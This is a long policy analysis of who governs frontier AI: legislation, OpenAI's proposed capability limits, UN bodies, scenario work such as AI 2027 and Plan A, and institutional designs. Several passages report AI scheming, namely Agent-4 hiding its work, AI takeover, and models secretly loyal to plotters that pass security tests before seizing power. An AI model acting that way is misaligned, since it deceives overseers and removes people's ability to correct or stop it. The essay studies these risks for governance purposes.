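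Other members of Congress want to go much further than the states. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Either bill would have an elected legislature make the basic decision. Neither had become law by early December, and Trump would probably veto them.

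### A limit on capability, and who would hold the ruler

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI development, using a measure called *perplexity* as the common standard (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and show that they have adequate safeguards before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*; Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Under their plan, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They added that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

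Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next word fragment a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Companies usually report the *loss*, which is the logarithm of perplexity, so a lower loss means better prediction. According to OpenAI's figures in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.1. Under an agreed limit, no company's model could go below a set loss until the company's ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a specified milestone.

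Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with his company's figures and two serious objections. One is that each company tests its models on its own private code, so the scores are not comparable. Suppose the companies set a minimum score of 0.70, where a lower score means the model predicts code better. A company whose code is hard to predict might score its model at 0.75, although the same model would score 0.65 on a rival's tidier code. The model would be within the limit on the company's own test but not on the rival's, and neither company could check the other's score.

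Kaplan also objects that perplexity measures only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A cap on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". Christiano fears that this kind of training could teach AI agents to seek power.

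The Rupture Brief points out that neither of OpenAI's essays names an outside verifier or a government overseer. Kaplan, however, suggests putting independent evaluators inside the companies. They could run the same secret test on every company's models, which would deal with his objection about private code. The evaluators would still need someone to report to, and someone to act if a company went over the limit.

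Every candidate for enforcing the limit has problems. If the companies enforced it themselves as a coalition, each would have to trust the others not to cheat. Their agreement to hold back products might also be illegal under American competition law unless the government authorised it. The Standards Authority could run the test, but it has no known power to punish anyone. The European Commission could keep an offending model out of Europe, but that would not stop a company from building it. The US government could do more than any of them, but Trump has threatened companies that try to slow down.

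According to The Rupture Brief, Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its strongest models for a time in September, and that this had put it at a disadvantage to its rivals. That suggests the proposal is serious. But OpenAI chose when to stop and restart, and a common limit is meant to take away some of that choice.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

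The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends the experts and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two can come from the same country. The panel publishes a yearly report on what the evidence shows. Under the resolution that created the panel, the report must be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it.

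The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners, held in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Participants share experience, and the chairs publish a summary. The Dialogue cannot make rules, inspect companies or issue orders, and its remit excludes military AI.

The United States opposed even this panel, voting against its membership in February 2026. At a summit in India the same month, the American delegation called for the "rejection of global governance", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Many governments would like a stronger body. In September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, but the countries with the leading companies have not offered to give such a body any power.

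### Settled, pending or merely proposed

The table sorts these arrangements by who has the last word under each of them.

| Arrangement | Who has the last word | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Each company, over its own models | Coalition |
| Standards Authority, if it opens as planned | Its board, over companies that choose to join | Committee created by a coalition |
| Export controls | The President, through officials he can dismiss | Sole authority |
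| Pentagon designation | The same, unless a court overrules them | Sole authority, subject to the courts |
| Federal Trade Commission investigation | Commissioners, whom the President can dismiss | Committee in form, close to sole authority |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, subject to the courts | Committee that elected bodies gave its powers |
| State laws | Legislatures on disclosure, companies on releases | Democratic body, but only for disclosure |
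| Superintelligence ban | Congress, if it passed the bill | Democratic body (proposed) |
| Agreed capability limits | The companies that agree | Coalition (proposed) |
| UN panel and dialogue | Nobody, since both only advise | None |

Companies and governments have settled some narrow questions. California's legislature requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and they do. Companies and governments have not yet settled who decides whether a company may build or release a more capable model. In most of the United States, the company decides unless the President objects to that particular company. In Europe, the Commission can overrule the company but has not tried to. Several bodies claim authority over this decision and are still testing the limits of their powers.

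The accord comes closest to suspending the dispute, because it gave Trump a reason not to regulate and the companies a reason not to ask for regulation. But it did not stop the Federal Trade Commission's investigation or Anthropic's lawsuits, and within two months one signatory proposed limits that go well beyond it. A court might also award damages that change what risks companies are willing to take. The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology has helped bring a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents did on their own.

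More of the dispute will reach a critical point in January 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws take effect and a new Congress meets.

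## Scenarios and designs for controlling superintelligence

The New York and Illinois laws do not determine who would control superintelligence if a company built it. Some researchers have explored that question by writing *scenarios*, detailed stories of what might happen. Others have drafted rules for institutions that don't exist yet.

### What a story can show

A scenario can show that each step on a path could plausibly follow from the one before. Writing one requires working out who would do what and when, which phrases like "international oversight" leave vague. But a scenario can't show how likely the path is. If it has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole path has a chance of about 11 per cent. The institution at the end may be more likely than that, because other paths could lead to it, but a single scenario can't show how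 many such paths there are.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of this kind, by starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next. They threw out several drafts. According to the *AI 2027* website, they drew on feedback from over 100 people and about 25 war games, or tabletop exercises, in which people play roles such as a president or the head of an AI company and respond to each other's moves.

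War games are useful for finding moves that scenario writers missed, but the organisers choose the starting position and the players have no real power to lose. If a committee took control in 15 of 25 games, the margin of error on that 60% would be nearly 20 percentage points. Even a thousand games would measure only how such players behave, not how governments do.

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, credits it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. This is some evidence that its writers can forecast technology. But they thought their forecasts through the end of 2026 were much better grounded than the later ones, and the committee that ends up in control first appears in October 2027.

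### A committee takes charge

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has an AI, Agent-4, that does most of its research. The White House comes to fear both the AI and the company. It changes its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. It also considers replacing the chief executive, but backs off when employees protest. OpenAI's staff forced a similar retreat in 2023.

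Some of OpenBrain's researchers tell the Committee that Agent-4 may be working against its makers, and ask it to stop using the model. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the Committee votes 6–4 to carry on, and AIs kill humanity in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, two votes change and the Committee decides 6–4 against carrying on. Researchers then catch Agent-4 hiding its work, and the company shuts it down and builds safer models.

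OpenBrain loses its lead because of the slowdown. To restore it, the President closes the five next-best American projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence. The rival companies' leaders cooperate in return for places in the merged project. The Committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials. The President is the only member the scenario identifies as an elected politician.

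### What restrains the members

Whoever commands an army of superintelligent AIs could take over the country, and some members fantasise about doing so. The Committee adopts three safeguards:

- The full Committee must approve any change to the "Spec", the document that sets the AIs' goals and rules. Its formal orders also override those of individual leaders.
- The Spec tells the AIs not to help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs.
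- Every member can read the logs of every other member's conversations with the most powerful models, with help from staff and AI assistants.

The shared logs serve the same purpose as regular meetings in Svolik's account of dictatorships. A member who plots with an AI's help knows the others will notice. The logs protect members from each other, but they would not protect the public if most of the Committee's members agreed to seize power together.

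The Committee contains the President and several allies but few supporters of the opposition. During the 2028 presidential election, it still gives both parties the same access to its AI, partly out of idealism and partly because members might otherwise go to the press. The opposition candidate wants Congress to control the AIs instead of "an unelected committee". The Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow. Most voters accept this, and he wins.

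Kokotajlo and colleagues don't think this could last. In an appendix they argue that people would eventually realise how much power the Committee had and demand it back. The Committee would then have to give up control or use the AIs to end democracy, in which case it could probably stay in power indefinitely. They find both outcomes plausible. A member who wanted to share power could alert Congress, which would have real influence as long as the Committee was too divided to turn all the AIs against it. But some members might be ruthless, others might fear that superintelligent investigators would uncover their past crimes, and the AI might offer them a plan with almost no risk of failure.

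They also insist that the slowdown ending is a forecast, not a recommendation. It relies on luck, optimistic assumptions about alignment, and "virtuous people winning power struggles". They wrote the disastrous ending first and added this one because they wanted to depict something more hopeful. That hope may explain why the Committee behaves so well here, but not why they expected a committee at all, since it exists in both endings.

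### Plan A

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan that it does recommend. In the plan, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* assumes that the United States makes only good decisions. Every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it benefits from doing so.

In Alexander's summary of the deal, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones. The planners estimate that they could find 98.5 per cent of them. All of these chips go into data centres that both countries can audit. The planners also estimate that a government that hid the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to build something decisive with them, which limits how long the deal can be relied on.

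Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training models up to a shared limit on capability. The two governments raise the limit together, and people everywhere can use the resulting AIs. In the mid-2030s the governments pause when AIs match the best human minds, and put those AIs to work on alignment. Around 2040, if the governments are confident in the results, they give AIs the final say over a few decisions, such as whether to use nuclear weapons. Human leaders still make ordinary policy, but a president can no longer launch a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement, as American presidents have been able to do since Truman.

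Plan A would leave many firms close to the frontier, which makes it harder for any one of them to dominate. But the main decision, whether to raise the ceiling, requires the agreement of both governments, so each has a veto and the plan is a coalition of two in the terms used here. Other countries get data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth, but Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

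*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no actual decision procedures. The plan explains in detail how each government can monitor the other, but gives much less detail on how they would settle a disagreement. In the discussion of that post, the critic adds that once the deal was in place, either government could cripple the other's economy and could use that power in an unrelated quarrel, so leaders in Washington and Beijing would be accepting a definite danger to escape an uncertain one.

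Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the United States and China may both fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the capability thresholds and who inspects sites with military links. Alexander, for example, thinks China would agree to a deal because it is losing the race and would welcome an enforced tie, but that also gives the United States a reason to refuse. The scenario assumes that the United States would be wise enough to agree.

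A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that politicians who believed superintelligence was close and dangerous would probably take over the AI companies, while politicians who didn't believe it would have no reason to make a deal with China. The fictional President of *AI 2027* went some way towards such a takeover, so it is odd that the later plan leaves the companies under private control.

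### What the United States could decide alone

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that several democracies build AGI together. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. His model is Intelsat, the satellite organisation in which the United States initially held a majority of the votes.

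The project would have nine founders. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, matter to the supply of advanced chips. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more AI companies to do the work.

Voting power would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that agree not to train frontier models, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale to other countries and to companies, although companies would get no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

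| Decision | Could the United States take it alone? | Who could block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions | Yes | Nobody else, by voting |
| The AI's basic goals, its deployment, and the release of its *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) | No | Any four founders, or members with over a third of the votes |
| Decrypting the weights, which the founders would hold in parts | No | Any four founders |

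MacAskill's list of major decisions does not include starting a larger training run. If that counts as an ordinary decision, the United States could order the project to build superintelligence against the wishes of every other member. The other members could then only block its deployment. They could not stop the project from using the model internally to build the next one, the stage that worries Christiano most, unless that use counts as "deployment".

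The two-thirds rule is also weaker than it looks. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need nearly 15 more percentage points, almost exactly what the other founders hold together. But company-held shares carry no votes, so if companies bought the whole 23 per cent that is for sale, only 77 points would count. Two thirds of 77 is about 51, which the United States could reach alone. It would still need the support of five other founders, but the other founders are all close American partners, and New Zealand gave way to American pressure over nuclear exports to India in 2008.

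The partners would have some protection that does not depend on votes. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for every data centre. The Netherlands could also threaten to withhold the lithography machines that chip makers need. MacAskill admits that many such threats seem unlikely today, but thinks governments would act differently if they expected to lose all their power to whoever got AGI first.

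These voting rules are meant to be temporary. Under the draft treaty, members would agree on permanent ones within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat's members got a fairer deal when they renegotiated, but by then the Americans had already made the choices they cared about. In an AGI project, the most important choice might also come before the renegotiation and might be impossible to undo.

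### Shares in the company

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes much less change. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments all over the world could buy shares in them. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate the companies. It could block a product or halt development until a company met safety standards, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or impose punitive taxes on it.

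A later president might break that promise, just as a government might break its promise to a power company. Bostrom suggests writing the promise into laws and treaties, and placing data centres in several countries, whose governments could seize them if the United States broke it. Wide ownership should also help, because powerful people who own shares have a reason to defend property rights.

The obvious objection is that votes would follow wealth. A person with no savings can vote in an election but not at a shareholders' meeting. Bostrom accepts that this is unfair but compares it with ownership by the US government, using the *Gini coefficient*, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Bostrom puts the coefficient at about 0.89 for global wealth and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership. If the US government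 owned the project and every American had an equal stake, 4.2 per cent of the world's people would own all of it and the rest would have nothing. The coefficient would then be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96, which is more unequal.

The comparison works better for profits than for control. Someone with a majority of the votes decides everything, however widely the other shares are spread. Bostrom also allows for classes of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If 90 per cent of the shares had one vote, 9 per cent had ten and 1 per cent had a thousand, the top 1 per cent would carry about 85 per cent of the votes. Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be widely spread, but he prefers this model because it is close to what already exists, which makes a wide spread of both hard to rely on. Anthropic's flotation, for example, let the public buy shares but left its co-founders with a majority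 of the general vote.

### A council of two

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model. They want nobody to build superintelligence until it is safe, which could take decades. The institute has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

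Training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed, would be illegal. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve each one in person. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them at a declared site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to companies and universities but few hobbyists.

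An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. The Council would appoint a Director-General, whom it could recall, to run a technical body that keeps the limits up to date. In an emergency, the Director-General could change a limit alone, but the change would need the Council's approval to last beyond thirty days.

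Because the ban stays in force when the two governments disagree, either can stop the other from loosening it. But a council that needs both members' consent cannot punish either one, a problem Baruch wanted to fix in 1946. Scher and colleagues therefore leave much of the checking to each government's intelligence agencies. They acknowledge that tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, but they think the present course is worse because it could leave control of superintelligence to "perhaps 1-10 individuals".

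### The five questions

| | Who appoints the deciders? | How much do their votes count? | Who can veto? | What must they disclose? | Who can remove them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*'s Committee | The White House and the companies | Equally, it seems | Possibly every member, over the AIs' rules | Their AI logs, to each other | Voters can replace the President; nobody clearly can remove the executives |
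| Plan A | Each government | Equally for the United States and China, hardly at all for others | Either of the two | Their data centres' work, to each other's auditors | Each country's own political system |
| MacAskill's project | Member governments | By investment, with 52% for the United States | The United States, or four other founders on major decisions | Unclear, and strict security would limit it | Presumably the governments that sent them |
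| Bostrom's model | Shareholders | By number and class of shares | The host government | What the law requires of a listed company | Shareholders |
| The 2025 agreement | The American and Chinese governments | Equally | Either government | Chips and larger training runs, to the technical body | Their own governments |

In the two plans that depend on China, a government that its public cannot vote out would hold half of the control. American voters could replace their president, but the new president would need China's consent to change the rules without ending the deal. This requirement makes the promise believable, but it also limits voters' influence over the policy.

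### Why the designs look alike

All five give control to a small body or to a few governments. This is much weaker evidence that insiders prevail than five experts' opinions would be, because most of the authors chose these forms because they assumed the powerful would accept nothing broader.

MacAskill puts political feasibility first among the aims of an international project. He calls his list of founders unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, and gives the United States a majority because he thinks it would not join otherwise. Scher and colleagues write that power in their agreement "reflects the underlying geopolitical realities". Bostrom accepts that a project run by the United Nations could be more inclusive, but doubts that those who now hold power would fund it. Designing an institution that strong states would accept, on the assumption that they will insist on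 control, provides no evidence for that assumption.

The five designs also have connected authors, so they represent far fewer than five separate judgements, as with regulatory agencies that copied one another. The same group produced *AI 2027* and Plan A. Two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, commented on drafts of the 2025 agreement, and both *AI 2027* and MacAskill draw on Forethought's earlier work on Intelsat.

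*AI 2027* is a partial exception, since it was written to predict what would happen rather than to sell. Its Committee is therefore a real forecast, but only one, and it comes from people who had more reason to think about company boards and presidents than about parliaments. War games could test it better if the organisers recruited legislators, trade unionists and local officials as well as AI experts, gave some of them something to withhold, and recorded who had final authority at the end of every game.

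The designs could still affect what happens. Alexander says that the AI Futures Project published Plan A because it believes the future belongs to whoever has a plausible plan ready when a crisis comes, and MacAskill wrote his draft treaty in case political feeling suddenly changed. Bostrom's model lets Congress pass a law to stop a company, but none of the five designs gives routine decision-making power to a legislature, a referendum or a citizens' assembly like Landemore and Tang's. A government that needed a plan within weeks might adopt one of these designs, and the public would then be left out partly because researchers had expected it to be.

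## Who can hold the directors of advanced AI to account

In 1953 the political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that it was "scarcely debatable" that democratic processes did not work well for atomic energy policy (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, a nuclear policy blog, 2016). In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985), he asked whether the public should therefore leave such decisions to a qualified few. Most designs for controlling superintelligence would do roughly that, so his objections to guardianship apply to them too.

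### The case for guardians, and Dahl's reply

Dahl defined *guardianship*, an idea he traced to Plato, as rule by a minority better qualified than everyone else. True guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge and *virtue*, meaning the ability and will to pursue the public good. Dahl thought nuclear weapons policy supported guardianship about as well as any policy could, because few subjects are as complicated and none could hurt as many people. He also conceded that corrupt dictators who call themselves guardians don't refute the idea, since democratic ideas would fail an equally harsh test.

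Dahl's main reply was that expertise does not settle moral questions. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture he drew from the book, Dahl (1985) asked whether a country that has lost its cities should destroy the enemy's in return. An expert on missile accuracy is no better qualified to answer that than anyone else.

Experts' technical advice rests partly on hunches about how the world works. When the United States put several warheads on each missile, many critics used common sense to predict that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, which made arms control harder, and by the 1980s the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides go back to one warhead per missile.

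Dahl's third objection concerns risk. In an example he took from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would certainly save 200. Another has a one in three chance of saving all 600 and a two in three chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 on average, so comparing the averages doesn't settle which is better. Most people prefer the first but switch to the second when the researchers word the same choice differently, and sophisticated respondents switch as often as naive ones.

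A committee in charge of AI might have to decide whether to release a model now that would certainly save 10,000 lives through better medicine, but has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that kills a million. The expected number of deaths equals the number of lives saved. Experts can improve the estimates, but they have no special authority to say whether the risk is worth taking.

Dahl accepted *delegating* decisions, because people who delegate can set the terms and take the power back. He worried that citizens who know too little to set the terms have *alienated* their authority, or given it away. FPIF's *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival But Democracy* quotes his warning that "the external forms of democracy clothe a de facto regime of guardianship". Even presidents could know too little to set the terms. The official who oversaw the briefcase with the nuclear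 launch codes under several presidents later wrote that none of them had received more than one briefing on its contents, and that none could open it himself.

### What an expert committee can do better

Dahl's argument still leaves experts much to do. Legislators cannot test a model for hidden abilities, and they would struggle to meet at short notice if a model started copying itself. The student experiments also suggest that a group does better than one person when its members share a goal.

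*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) makes a good case for a board of technical experts to oversee a US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. With legal authority from Congress, the board could refuse to let the project train a new model or give an existing one wider permissions. It would need that power early, because a model could escape or help someone steal it during training, before any voter had heard of it.

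The project's technical staff would report to the board at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability listed as dangerous. Staff who disagreed with their managers could argue their case anonymously through a representative. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

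Someone would still have to decide how much risk the board may accept, and for what benefit. Congress could set a limit and leave the board to apply it, which would suit dangers that testers can measure. But if credible estimates of the chance of losing control range from 1 to 50 per cent, the board would have to choose which estimate to believe, and its choice would determine whether a system met a limit of 5 per cent.

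### Those who grant power and those who live with it

Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, describe two models of who is entitled to judge the powerful. In the *delegation* model, it is the people or organisations that gave them their power. In the *participation* model, it is the people their decisions affect.

In national elections, accountability to those who grant power is hard to distinguish from accountability to those who live under it, because voters do both. At the World Bank, these are different groups. Its chief economist, Joseph Stiglitz, had to leave after antagonising the US government, which holds more votes than any other member. Under the delegation model, in which officials answer to those who grant them power, this was accountability working properly, but poor people affected by the Bank's loans had no part in it.

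The difficulty with the participation model is deciding who counts as affected. Grant and Keohane point out that anyone who buys petrol could claim a say in OPEC. Advanced AI might affect nearly everybody, and no institution allows everybody to judge a company. The same gap exists for nuclear weapons. Van Buuren, in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, concludes that no theory of nuclear strategy makes the weapons compatible enough with democracy. Even a perfectly democratic decision to use them would exclude the foreigners they killed.

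Grant and Keohane list seven ways of holding power to account in world politics. They omit elections because there is no global electorate, but Keohane's *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* includes them in a list of eight that is not limited to global institutions. The table adds elections to the seven and applies all eight to four bodies that might direct AI. The entries are inferences from Grant and Keohane's account.

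| Mechanism | Company board committee | Industry body | Coalition of states | Elected legislature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical: a superior disciplines a subordinate | The full board can replace its members | Its board can dismiss staff | Each government can recall its own officials | Party leaders can demote members |
| Supervisory: one organisation oversees another | State attorneys general, at OpenAI | Nobody, without government backing | Nobody | Nobody |
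| Fiscal: a funder withholds money | The company it oversees | The companies it oversees | Governments can cut off the joint staff | Nobody, since it sets the budget |
| Legal: a court enforces rules | Courts can penalise the company, but seldom the members | Courts, mainly under competition law | Hardly any court | Courts can strike down its laws |
| Market: investors or customers leave | Both, if the harm bothers them | Members can leave | Little effect on great powers | Lenders, on economic policy |
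| Peer: similar organisations stop cooperating | Other companies | Other standards bodies | Other states | Little effect |
| Reputational: public esteem falls | Strong for a famous brand | Weak if few people know it exists | Weak if the public at home approves | Strong before an election |
| Electoral: voters remove the deciders | Nobody | Nobody | Voters in the democratic members | Voters |

The fiscal mechanism works against accountability for the company committee and the industry body, because the organisations that fund them are the ones they are supposed to restrain. Shareholders are not much help either, because Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect them to object when a company gains at outsiders' expense.

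Grant and Keohane argue that bodies like the World Bank, which critics often accuse of answering to nobody, are more accountable than powerful states. Their reason is that governments supervise and fund such bodies, while only peers and reputation reliably constrain a great power from outside. A council of two great powers would therefore be harder to hold to account than an agency funded by many governments.

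Accountability differs from checks, which stop an action beforehand. The power of OpenAI's safety committee to veto a model's release is a check. Accountability comes afterwards, although fear of it can make people careful in advance. That fear has less effect if the people responsible expect a disaster to leave nobody able to punish them.

### If rulers no longer need people

All these mechanisms work only if people carry out the penalty. A court ruling against a president takes effect only if officials obey it, and a defeated president leaves because guards and generals would not help him stay. The allies in Svolik's model and the citizens in Acemoglu and Robinson's have leverage for a similar reason.

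Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove the protection that comes from leaders needing soldiers and officials to cooperate. A head of government or military commander could replace these people with AI systems that obey only one person. The leaders of an AI project could also train models to be secretly loyal to them. The models would pass security tests, the armed forces would install them, and the loyalty would become apparent only when the models seized power. A small group could also keep the strongest models for itself and use them to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons.

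If a coup needs 1,000 people and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. A thousand copies of one AI model would not restore the protection that 1,000 people provided, because if one copy is secretly loyal to the plotters, the others are too.

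Davidson and his co-authors want AI projects to forbid their models to help with a coup, whoever gives the order, and to check them for secret loyalties. They want projects to share their strongest systems with several parties so that no small group has sole access. They also want governments to set rules for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers. If one supplier's models were secretly loyal to its chief executive, the other suppliers' models could still resist. Using several suppliers would also address the Pentagon's worry about Anthropic's influence over its own models better than excluding the company does.

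There are several objections:

- The people who would run the safeguards are often the people they are meant to restrain. A president can approve a purchase from one supplier, and a chief executive can choose the auditors. Outsiders would have to establish the safeguards while leaders still depended on human staff.
- An AI that refuses illegal orders has to judge what is illegal. In a constitutional crisis, when two people both claim to be president, its judgement could decide the outcome.
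- Sharing powerful models with more people makes theft and misuse more likely.
- A government still needs people to repair equipment, drive lorries and guard buildings. Capable robots might take over those jobs much later than AI takes over office work, which would give the public longer to respond.

A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* says a successful human coup would be some sign that alignment works, since the AIs would have handed power to the person who gave the orders. But the commenter thinks an attempted coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned AIs to take power for themselves, because the plotters would have to trust the AIs and could not easily use people to control them.

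No country has had a coup in which AI replaced human supporters, so the argument that one could happen rests on what AI may become able to do. The argument is weakest on timing, because the need for human cooperation will probably fall gradually and unevenly. Even a partial fall would matter, since a ruler who needs 10,000 loyal people instead of a million has far fewer to satisfy.

### When nobody can follow the reasoning

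An AI could also be given authority openly. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks whether a superintelligent system could legitimately govern even a narrow subject, such as checking that countries keep a treaty. He assumes favourable conditions, in which the system at least tries to do its job and human institutions can suspend it and must periodically renew its authority.

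Rost tests this arrangement against six conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | Result for a superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | An overseer can see, question and penalise | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |
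| Non-domination | People can contest its power effectively | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It handles only what lower levels cannot | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Society can cope if it breaks down | Fails, but better design might help |

A large gap in ability defeats the first condition because it makes a system's reasoning incomprehensible: people cannot follow it even when they can see every step. Better tools or disclosure could fix reasoning that is merely opaque, as when a company keeps its software secret, because the problem there is that nobody can see it. Non-domination fails because people cannot effectively contest a system that outthinks them in every dispute, even if it treats them well.

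The remaining two failures are more familiar. If a system does everything better than existing institutions, legislatures will keep giving it more responsibilities, and each transfer may be democratic. Relying on one system also means a single fault could affect everything it runs.

Rost's most useful point is that the safeguards start to fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still judge inflation and replace its governors. Suppose three such safeguards each miss serious misconduct one time in ten. All three will miss it one time in a thousand if they fail independently, but one time in ten if they fail together because the same overseers lack the understanding that all three require.

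One objection is that Rost's test guarantees that the system will fail, since the conditions come from democratic theory and the system is by definition beyond human understanding. He answers that existing institutions get mixed results on the same conditions, so the test does not reject everything. This only partly answers the objection, because none of those institutions is beyond human understanding.

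Another objection is that people already judge experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. Patients judge surgeons by results, and legislators hire rival experts. Rost accepts that results could justify authority when the gap in understanding is modest. With a much larger gap, an AI could influence the measures people use to judge it, and the rival experts would have to be other AIs. He thinks several systems checking one another might help, if their makers differed enough that the systems did not share the same faults.

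### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

A superintelligence might have the knowledge that Dahl thought no human guardians could have. A public argument over whether it should then govern began on 25 November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that executives at other companies were objecting to a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. An old company slide, disclosed in a lawsuit, described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

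Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted humans to surrender control to AI. He said no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He called government by AI a "terrible idea" and said the case against autocracy applied to it equally (Open Magazine, *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance*). He also accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

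According to Open Magazine's summary of the Axios report, some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand decisions over to AI eventually and think it sometimes should. Rost considers the strongest case for government by AI to be that institutions exist to produce good results. If an AI reliably made fairer decisions than politicians, people would suffer from keeping politicians in charge. Rost replies that people would need an independent way to tell that the results were good.

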